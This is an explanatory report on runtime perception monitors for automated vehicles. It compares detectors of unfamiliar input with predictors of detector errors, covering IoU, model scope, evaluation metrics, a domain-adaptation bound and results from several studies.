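# Should runtime perception monitors detect distribution shift or predict perception failures?

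## What can a runtime perception monitor be asked to detect?

An automated vehicle uses machine-learned software, called the perception system, to turn camera images and other sensor data into a list of cars, pedestrians and other objects. The vehicle plans its path from that list. A runtime perception monitor is a component that checks the perception system while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when the vehicle should not rely on the list. Perception mistakes can be fatal. *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, cites an Uber vehicle that killed a pedestrian with a bicycle in 2018 after failing to detect and track the pedestrian correctly.

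Researchers disagree about what should trigger a runtime perception monitor's alarm. Some build monitors that flag input unlike the perception model's training data, because training has not prepared the model for it. Others build monitors that predict the model's errors directly, because models handle many unfamiliar scenes correctly and make many of their mistakes in familiar ones. Comparing the two approaches requires care in defining unfamiliar input and errors, and in weighing the consequences of an alarm.

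### What the detector outputs, and when it is wrong

Cameras produce images, which are grids of coloured pixels. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points that is dense nearby and sparse far away. Deep neural networks then identify objects in this data. These networks are models with many layers of adjustable numbers fitted to labelled examples. The control software then plans a path and steers.

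The object detector is the most important network here. For each object, it outputs a box (a rectangle in a camera image, a cuboid in a lidar cloud), a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Engineers choose a confidence threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes more phantom objects but also more real ones.

To grade a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together:

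IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Whether a detector's output counts as wrong depends partly on the chosen threshold for overlap (IoU) between the detected box and the true one. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Most applications use a threshold of 0.5, which makes this a match. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.7 for detecting runways from a landing aircraft. At that threshold, the detector's box matches nothing, and the same output contains two errors: a false positive (a box with no real object) and a false negative (a real object with no box).

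*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways a detector can go wrong: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, give the wrong class, or give the wrong size. Missed objects get the most attention in driving because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, the planning software receives no sign that anything is missing, and the detector may otherwise seem to be working well.

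Many monitors accept or reject a whole frame (one image or one lidar sweep), so researchers also need a rule for calling a frame wrong. Dario and colleagues count a frame as wrong if it contains any false positive or any missed object. This rule makes sense for their test images, which each show exactly one runway. It is severe for a street with thirty parked cars, where missing one distant car makes the whole frame wrong.

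### Where the monitor sits, and what follows an alarm

A monitor can read the perception model's input, the values inside its layers, or its output, which is how *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) classifies monitors. There are no ground-truth labels on the road, so the monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs. Cheng and colleagues name several: disagreement with another sensor, a violation of physics, an object that flickers from frame to frame, or an unusual pattern inside the network.

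When a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle needs a fallback. Yatbaz and colleagues describe a handover to the human driver if one is on call, and a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as a safe stop, if not. Both fallbacks carry risks, so a false alarm can be dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note that a handover can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

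A monitor's usefulness also depends on how soon it raises an alarm. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.4 metres between frames if its perception runs at ten frames a second. If the alarm comes ten frames after the detector loses a pedestrian, the car has already travelled about 14 metres in which it could have been braking.

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, includes a monitor of this general kind, which the company calls a degradation detection system. It is meant to detect when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has identified nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that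 impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes, and in each of those the software had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) required Tesla to state how much time passes between when the view is first obscured, when the system recognizes this, when it alerts the driver and when it disengages.

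### Unfamiliar, wrong, dangerous

The Tesla crashes combined three conditions that a monitor might detect: glare or dust had changed the input, the detector had missed a car, and the vehicle was about to hit that car. Each can occur without the others, and a monitor needs different information to detect each one. It needs only a record of the training data to judge whether an input is unfamiliar, but it needs some knowledge of the particular model to judge whether an output is wrong. To judge whether the vehicle is in danger, it also needs the vehicle's speed and position and how the planner will use the output. Someone evaluating only the detector would count a missed pedestrian on the sidewalk and a missed pedestrian in the lane as the same error.

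Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give exact definitions for the first two conditions. Let f be the perception model and Ω(x) the true answer for an input x. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An ideal error monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects the rest. For a detector, "f(x) = Ω(x)" means that the boxes match under the chosen IoU rule. The in-distribution domain, D_ID, is the set of inputs drawn from the distribution that produced the training data, and an ideal novelty monitor accepts exactly those inputs. D_ID depends only on the task and the data, whereas D_f is specific to one model and will probably change when the model is retrained. A monitor that worked before retraining therefore needs to be tested again afterward.

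The in-distribution domain has no clear boundary. Researchers conventionally count the held-out test images of the training dataset as in-distribution, but this convention does not define where the domain ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. It is hard to say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

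Distribution shift, the difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained on, also takes different forms. In a covariate shift, known things look different, as cars do in fog or glare. In a semantic shift, the scene contains a kind of thing the model was never taught. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road when the model's training classes did not include dogs. They call this novelty, and use "semantic shift" for known things in unusual forms, such as an overturned truck. The distinction matters because a model can still identify a car in fog correctly but has no correct label to give the dog.

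A frame can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the detector can be right or wrong about it, which gives four cases. The table shows an imagined frame for each case, for a detector trained on clear daytime footage of city streets. It also gives each case an invented count out of 100 frames, which the arithmetic below uses.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Noon, clear sky; the pedestrian on the crossing has a correct box. 76 frames | Noon, clear sky; a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van has no box (an in-distribution error). 6 frames |
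| **Unfamiliar input** | Light fog; every car has a correct box (the model generalises). 12 frames | Low sun in the lens; the car ahead has no box. 6 frames |

A third set partly overlaps with these. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions, such as weather, roads and speeds, in which the system is meant to work. If this vehicle's ODD is "city streets, by day, no snow", all four frames lie inside it, including the two on which the detector fails. A snowy street lies outside it, even if the detector boxes every car there correctly. If the training footage included a motorway, a motorway frame would be familiar, and the detector might handle it perfectly, but it would still be outside the ODD. Training data does sometimes fall outside an ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images of a public runway dataset against the landing positions and angles in their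 ODD, and only 64% complied.

The ODD is the easiest of the three to monitor because the vehicle can often check it with simple rules on position, speed and weather. But an ODD check cannot detect the hidden pedestrian at noon.

"Model scope" also has another meaning in this literature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) builds on guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, which separates monitoring of the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. The paper calls an input out of scope when that representation lacks the features on which the model normally bases its answer, even if the model guesses correctly. This report uses Guérin and colleagues' definition, under which an input is in scope if the model's answer is right and out of scope otherwise.

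### Three kinds of monitor

A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from the training data, and its designers fit it without examples of failure. A simple one records the normal range of brightness in the training images and flags any frame outside that range.

A failure predictor learns from labelled successes and failures of a particular perception model to estimate whether that model's output on the current frame is wrong. Among recent examples, *TRIM* uses statistics from inside a lidar detector over several frames to look for missed objects, and *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) targets safety-critical objects that a detector misses.

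A performance monitor estimates the perception model's accuracy on a single frame or over a stretch of driving, without access to the true labels. It can raise an alert when the estimate drops suddenly or falls below a set level.

In many of these papers, "introspection" means judging a model's reliability at runtime, often from its internal activations. Yatbaz and colleagues use the term broadly enough to cover all three kinds.

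The names describe how engineers build a monitor, but they don't determine how it is tested. A researcher can, for example, measure how well a novelty detector finds wrong outputs. Guérin and colleagues argue that "out-of-distribution" and "out-of-model-scope" are ways of evaluating monitors, and that the same method can be evaluated either way.

### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors output a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. If we call the frames a monitor should reject "bad" and the rest "good", several standard measures apply.

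- Recall is the share of bad frames that the monitor rejects.
- Precision is the share of rejected frames that really were bad.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good frames that the monitor rejects. Researchers often quote it at 95% recall, that is, with the threshold set so that the monitor catches 95% of the bad frames.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random bad frame a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

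The meaning of each figure depends on what the test counted as "bad". For example, an AUROC of 0.95 for telling foggy frames from clear ones gives no information about missed pedestrians.

A monitor's precision also depends on how rare the bad frames are. If a detector is wrong on 20 frames in 1,000, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 20% at 95% recall catches 19 errors and rejects 196 good frames, so its precision is only 9%. At ten frames a second, that is about two false alarms every second, more than any vehicle could brake for.

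*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures that account for such drawbacks. In their general form, all three are averaged over the situations in the ODD. Safety gain is the vehicle's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it. Residual hazard is the safety the vehicle would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor. Availability cost is the progress on its journey that the vehicle loses because of the monitor.

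Nobody can compute these exactly for a real road, so researchers estimate them on a labelled test set. In the simplest version, which Dario and colleagues use, every wrong frame counts as equally hazardous. With n frames, true answers y, and m(x) = 1 when the monitor rejects a frame:

Safety gain (SG) = (number of frames with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n

Residual hazard (RH) = (number of frames with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n

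Availability cost (AC) = (number of frames with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n

SG and RH always add up to the detector's own error rate. SG divided by that error rate is the monitor's recall, and AC divided by the share of correct frames is its false-alarm rate.

The detector is wrong on 12 of the 100 frames in the table above. A flawless novelty detector rejects all 18 unfamiliar frames and nothing else. An imperfect failure predictor might catch 9 of the 12 errors, whether in familiar or unfamiliar frames, and also reject 11 frames the detector got right.

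| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | Recall on errors | Precision on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Flawless novelty detector | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 50% | 33% |
| Imperfect failure predictor | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 75% | 45% |
| Flawless failure predictor | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The novelty detector identifies unfamiliar frames perfectly but still misses half of the 12 errors, because the invented counts place half of them on familiar frames. If all 12 had been on unfamiliar frames, it would have caught every one. Experiments are needed to find out how errors actually divide between familiar and unfamiliar input.

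Researchers have since applied the three measures to driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for instance, uses them to benchmark a monitor built from fuzzy rules. But the simple version of the measures considers only the detector's output, not the danger to the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to show how much this can matter. Their car braked whenever its detector placed a pedestrian in a critical zone ahead, and in each run a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. Their monitor checked the image contrast and whether boxes were consistent from frame to frame, and any alarm stopped the car. They ran the scenario 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and sensor noise.

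The monitor did well when scored on detector errors, with SG 0.187, RH 0.060 and AC 0.065. It caught about three quarters of the wrong frames with little loss of availability. The same runs gave SG 0.075, RH 0.075 and AC 0.800 when scored on collisions and time spent moving. About 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. It prevented half of those accidents, but the car lost most of its driving time. The loss was this large partly because the car stopped instantly and stayed stopped, so one early false alarm kept it still for the rest of the run. A car that slowed down and then carried on would have lost less time.

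## Why treat unfamiliar input as a warning, and do novelty detectors measure it?

Engineers fit a neural network to a finite set of examples, which does not determine how it behaves on input unlike them. Huang, Kroening and colleagues were early to raise this concern, in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The space of possible images is too large for any training set to cover, so it is reasonable to expect good results only near the training examples. They were most concerned about inputs far from the training data that the network still labels with high confidence.

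### The case for novelty detection

Designers can build a novelty detector from data they already have, because it needs no examples of failure. They usually use the perception model's training data to fit what Guérin and colleagues call a one-class classifier, a model of normal data that rejects everything else. Examples of failure are harder to collect, because a good object detector fails only a few times per hour of driving, people have to label the failures, and they must be collected again whenever the detector is retrained.

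The same property lets a novelty detector catch threats that nobody has listed. A team that has collected failures in fog, rain and glare has no examples of a mattress sliding off a truck, but a novelty detector can flag the mattress if it looks different enough from the training data. Some designers train with labelled examples of unfamiliar input, and according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), this tends to work better. But it requires complete and accurate labelled data, which no one can assemble for inputs that nobody has anticipated.

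A monitor that reads only the camera image is also independent of the perception model. Keser, Orhan and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that the inner layers of a vehicle's network may be proprietary or otherwise inaccessible. An input-only monitor doesn't need them, and it can stay in place when engineers retrain the perception model on the same data.

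Finally, a model cannot correctly name a class it was never taught, so, as Guérin and colleagues observe, an alarm about a new class never rejects a correct answer. The argument is strongest for a classifier, which gives a whole image one label. It is weaker for an object detector, which can box every car and pedestrian in a street scene correctly even when there is an unknown animal by the road.

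These arguments have influenced designs for real vehicles and attracted interest from aviation regulators. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an "anomaly monitor" compares the current input with the training data. If the scene is unfamiliar, the vehicle switches from learned perception to a simpler path that uses no AI. Engineers can then use these scenes to train the next version, so the monitor is useful even when the perception model would have handled them correctly.

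### What the mathematics guarantees

The best-known mathematical support comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They considered a classifier that learns in one setting, the source S, and then works in another, the target T. For any yes/no classifier h from a set H of possible classifiers, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

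- ε_T(h) is the classifier's error rate in use, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the training domain, which engineers can estimate on held-out test data.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree in S with how often they disagree in T. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces, so ½d lies between 0 and 1.
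- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one classifier could do well in both places.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In use, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, this disagreement rate is at most ½d higher in use than in the training domain, where it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

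Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell source frames from target frames. The divergence is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it separates them perfectly. If it misclassifies 10% of dry-road frames and 10% of wet-road frames, then d = 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. For a model with 2% error on dry roads and a λ of 1%, the bound caps the error on wet roads at 2% + 80% + 1% = 83%, though the actual error could still be 2%.

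A toy case shows how little the divergence reveals about the actual error. A rule calls an object a vehicle if it is longer than 2 metres, and H contains every rule of the form "longer than t metres". The training objects are spread evenly between 0 and 4 metres, and the rule is right about all of them. The car then reaches a road where every object is between 8 and 12 metres long. The rules with t = 4 and t = 12 disagree about every new object and about none of the old ones, so ½d has its maximum value, 1. The original rule calls every new object a vehicle, so its error on this road depends on how many of them are vehicles.

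| New objects | ½d | λ | Cap on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buses and lorries | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| All hedges and walls | 1 | 0.5 | 150% (no limit) | 100% |

The lengths are identical in the two rows, so a monitor that measures only lengths could not tell the rows apart. The rows differ in λ, which cannot be computed without labels from the new road. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this general kind seem inevitably to include such a term, which cannot be estimated.

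The bound therefore supports novelty detection in one direction. If the divergence and λ are both small, error in use cannot be much higher than error in the training domain. A large divergence removes that guarantee, but the error may not have risen at all. Even with no divergence, the model still makes the in-distribution errors measured by ε_S, and a perfect novelty detector accepts the inputs that cause them.

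A monitor in a car also has to judge a single frame, whereas the theorem concerns average error over a whole population of inputs. Estimating d from samples adds an error term that grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. With a VC dimension of one million, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 80 billion unlabelled frames from each domain. For a modern network, the theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why shift matters than for calculating a bound on error.

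### Three ways to score unfamiliarity

Novelty detectors replace the divergence with a score for a single input. They fall into three main families. In each formula below, a higher score means a less familiar input.

**Input statistics.** The designers choose a description F(x) of the image, such as its average brightness, and estimate how densely the training images populate each value of it:

s(x) = −log p(F(x))

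If average brightness in training follows a bell curve with mean 110 and standard deviation 20, a glare-filled frame at 190 is four standard deviations above the mean and scores 8 points higher than a typical frame. F can also be a long list of numbers from a separate neural network. In either case, the score doesn't involve the perception model.

**Distance in feature space.** A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, its features e(x), just before choosing a label. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class c:

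s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ records how much the features vary within classes in training, and its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they normally vary a lot. A step of 3 units adds 9 to the score along a direction with variance 1, but only 1 along a direction with variance 9.

**Output confidence.** The classifier's last step produces a probability for each class it knows. The simplest confidence score uses the largest of these:

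s(x) = 1 − max over k of p(k | x)

Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give a score of 0.03, and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.60. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

### What features and confidence actually measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the last two families do not measure what their designers want, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance in feature space shows whether the input produces atypical features, and a confidence score shows whether the classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign.

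Their example is a classifier that separates cats from dogs. Training teaches it features that distinguish the two animals from each other, but not necessarily features that distinguish them from anything else. If a photograph of an airplane happens to share some of the features it learned, the classifier may confidently label the airplane a cat or a dog, even though it looks like neither.

Li and colleagues reproduced the problem with a small network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the trained classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. A second network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled many dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold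 could have separated the two.

Li and colleagues built an "oracle" to test whether the scoring formula, rather than the features, limits novelty detection. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and extracted features for both familiar images and images from outside those classes. They then trained a simple linear classifier on labeled examples of both groups to tell them apart. No real monitor has such labels, so the oracle's performance on held-out images estimates the best that any score could do with those features. On the harder test sets, the oracle still failed to separate the groups cleanly. Even for the largest network, which had learned from internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect.

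Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, though that is a little strong because a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot. Ordinary detectors also had a problem that doesn't depend on the ceiling. They did much worse than the oracle, largely because most feature directions were irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers could choose those directions only by looking at the unfamiliar images first, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

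Confidence scores also did poorly in a large-scale test. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks against three collections of unfamiliar images: other object classes, wildlife and textures. They set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, it also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. They call this the false-positive rate, though it counts unfamiliar images that get through, not false alarms. For the largest network, the rate was still between 45% and 56%, depending on the collection.

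Confidence scores can also make familiar input look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. A classifier is unsure about these photographs even though they come from its training distribution. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC of confidence scores fell to about 0.6. A crowded junction might cause a similar problem for a perception monitor because the scene is ordinary but hard to label.

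### Attempts to repair the scores

One remedy is outlier exposure, in which engineers add images from outside the known classes to the training data and train the network to assign equal probability to every label for those images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on images with covariate shift.

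That drawback matters for driving because a perception model that recognises a car in fog is more useful than one that has learned to be unsure about everything unusual. Li and colleagues note that network designers deliberately make predictions stable under harmless changes, such as moving an object across the image. A monitor that uses those predictions to detect a change in the input works against that design. The experiment used small photographs and one type of network, so the 10% figure may not apply to a vehicle, but the conflict between the two aims would.

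Another remedy is to add an output class for everything else, which Huang and colleagues called a "dustbin" class. Li and colleagues later trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A vehicle's dustbin class would need examples resembling the unfamiliar objects the vehicle will meet, which removes much of the appeal of novelty detection.

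Designers can instead drop the classifier and model the density of the training data, as the first family of scores does. This comes closer to measuring whether an input is unfamiliar, but still doesn't measure it directly. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow an identical curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns low density to anything far from 0, so it flags −2 as readily as +2, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A score that increased with the input's value would reach 0.92, but choosing that score requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

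Every new frame differs from every training frame in some detail, so designers also have to choose which differences count as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If the breeds are equally common within each species, and the two species are equally common overall, a density model that tracks breeds will score each dog as 100 times less typical than each cat. Those scores don't help someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats. For road scenes, designers have to decide whether a new shade of paint, a new type of bus and a new country all count as unfamiliar, and the training data don't determine the answer.

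Some poor results in this field come from bad tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one of the trained classes had ended up in the supposedly unfamiliar set of a widely used benchmark. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, worse than chance, and rose to 0.911 after the researchers removed that class. But this doesn't vindicate the detectors that Li and colleagues examined. On a different set of benchmarks, the same paper measures a gap like the one they found, between an oracle and a detector without access to unfamiliar examples, and it treats the two findings as reinforcing each other.

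### Scoring the image with a separate network

To address the objection that a classifier's features are too narrow, Keser and colleagues used features from vision foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. They estimated the density of those features on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Their monitor is input-only because it doesn't use the perception network. For comparison, they computed standard novelty scores from a network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel in an image.

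Their best combination reached an AUROC of 0.95 on real road obstacles, 0.99 on artificial objects inserted into street scenes, and 1.00 on both dense synthetic fog and synthetic rain. Energy, a popular confidence-type score from the street-scene network, stayed at about 0.50 on all four. One score based on the network's gradients detected fog and rain almost perfectly, but its AUROC on the inserted objects was 0.45.

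These are strong results for input-only monitoring, though they depend heavily on the choice of network and density model. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar frames, the best combination accepted 2% of frames with inserted objects, while the other leading combinations accepted between 20% and 91%. But the best combination on inserted objects accepted about 35% of frames with real rain and 36% of frames with light synthetic fog. A team would have to choose a combination before knowing which shift it would meet.

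*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) suggests that broad features stop helping when unfamiliar images come from the same domain as the training data. It tested a monitor that scores novelty with the features of a general-purpose "teacher" network, using image collections that each cover a single domain. At the same 95% setting, the monitor accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of images showing new classes from the same domain. The new-class images share the camera type and visual style of the training data, so their features overlap.

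This complicates the case for novelty detection, because the argument that an alarm is bound to be correct applies to classes the model was never taught, and these detectors struggle most with new classes in a familiar setting, such as an unfamiliar animal on a clear day in a well-mapped street. Keser and colleagues' figure of 2% for inserted objects suggests otherwise, but a generative model painted those objects into the photographs, and the painting may leave traces that a monitor can detect. Their 16% for real obstacles is probably the better guide for roads, although it comes from a separate set of recordings, which may differ from the training data in more than the obstacles.

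### Failed novelty scores as signs of error

A score that fails as a test of novelty can still be useful to a vehicle. For example, a classifier may be unsure about a familiar but confusing image. Rejecting that image counts as a mistake in a strict novelty test, but it may be the right choice if the goal is to avoid wrong outputs.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 novelty scores on 56 versions of one network, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. It measured how well each score separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones and, using familiar images alone, wrong answers from right ones. The table gives AUROC for three of the scores. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the closest training examples in feature space, and GRAM uses statistics of the activations in many layers.

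| Score | Unfamiliar vs. familiar and correctly classified | Unfamiliar vs. familiar but misclassified | Wrong vs. right, familiar images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| GRAM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Output confidence is a poor novelty test when the network gets the familiar images wrong, because confidence is low on those images too. For the same reason, it is the best of the three at finding errors. GRAM is the purest novelty score, unaffected by whether the network is right, and it provides no information about errors on familiar images. Across the 56 networks, GRAM ranked second of the 21 scores at detecting unfamiliar images, and output confidence ranked low. Someone who used that ranking to choose a monitor for in-distribution errors would have picked one that performs at chance.

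The experiment used photographs of single objects, and a missed pedestrian is a different kind of error because there is no box whose confidence a monitor could read. Still, the experiment supports treating scores from inside the model as partial evidence about that model's reliability, and Dario and colleagues even class monitors that read internal features as error monitors. Krumpl and colleagues also found that a score's performance depended strongly on how the network had been trained, with particular pairings of score and training method accounting for 21% of the variation in AUROC. A monitor that uses these scores lacks the independence from the perception model that an input-only monitor has.

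Input-only scores can also carry some information about error. Keser and colleagues ran pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India, and used their monitor to discard the least familiar frames. They measured quality by mean IoU, which applies IoU to labelled regions instead of boxes and averages it over the classes. One network's mean IoU rose from 43.6% on all the frames to 44.7% on the most familiar three quarters, 46.9% on the most familiar half and 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. Two other networks showed the same trend. But the strictest filter rejected three frames in four to gain about six percentage points.

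## How often do unfamiliar input and wrong output come apart?

Guérin and colleagues (AAAI 2023) argue that perception models can be right on unfamiliar input and wrong on familiar input, so a novelty detector may not make a good error monitor. They also measured how many errors a perfect novelty detector would miss.

### Why unfamiliar and wrong are different targets

Guérin and colleagues first argue that the boundary of the in-distribution domain is unclear, as their brightened photographs showed. Even ordinary test images are doubtful cases. They cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that held-out images almost never lie "between" the training images, in the sense of being a weighted average of them. Strictly speaking, only the training images are certain to be in-distribution.

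Benchmarks use conflicting conventions for what counts as out-of-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for novelty detectors, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the right label is still "dog". Guérin and colleagues put blurred photographs in their out-of-distribution sets, so a monitor that rejects the blurry dog is correct under their convention but mistaken under OpenOOD's.

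Models handle some inputs outside the training distribution correctly, wherever its boundary is drawn. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) reports an extreme case, in which the shift was irrelevant to the robot's task. Two standard confidence-type scores flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test datasets as out-of-distribution, while a detector designed to respond only when the robot's performance got worse flagged 0.1%.

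Models also make mistakes on familiar inputs. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A perfect novelty detector would have to accept all 127, because they are training data. Guérin and colleagues consider this counterproductive, because the network's features for a misclassified image are probably unlike those of other images in its class, and a monitor might well detect the difference.

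They conclude that researchers should test monitors on errors directly. A stand-in is useful when the real goal can't be measured, but here researchers can run the network on existing labelled test sets and see which outputs are wrong. Others took a similar view at about the same time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposed redefining "in-distribution" to cover only the kind of images that the model labels correctly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, objected that most novelty detection methods are meant to catch a classifier's failures but are tested on whether the detector can spot a change of dataset. More recently, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) used errors as the target when studying how to set alarm thresholds.

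### Testing a perfect novelty detector on errors

Guérin and colleagues built their experiment from three collections of small images. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. The test images of each collection served as familiar input, and the researchers paired them with nine shifted sets:

- three sets of images from other collections, showing classes that the network had not learned
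- three covariate shifts, in which they brightened, blurred or pixelated the familiar test images
- three adversarial attacks, which make small, deliberate changes to an image to cause a wrong label.

This gave 27 shifted datasets. They ran two types of network on each, for a total of 54 scenarios.

The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has in practice. It rejected every shifted image and accepted every familiar one. They then scored it on how well it caught the network's errors.

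For new classes, the detector's median recall was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those 18 scenarios. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Recall was lower for covariate shifts and attacks. The network labels some of those shifted images correctly, so errors on familiar images make up a larger share of all its errors. Precision was 1 for new classes, where no answer can be right, but it dropped considerably for the other shifts because the detector rejected correct outputs.

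### Why the rankings change

The researchers also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, use the network's features. Outside-the-Box records the range of each feature in the training data and rejects images whose features fall outside it. The other four were output confidence, energy, and a version of each that first clips unusually large activations (ReAct). For each pair of monitors, the researchers tested statistically whether one consistently beat the other, first at finding shifted images and then at finding errors.

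The monitors ranked differently when the target was errors than when it was shifted images. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on errors but did not stand out on shifted images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see on errors.

The rankings differ because a novelty test counts rejecting a misclassified familiar image as a false alarm and rejecting a correctly classified unfamiliar image as a success. An error test does the opposite.

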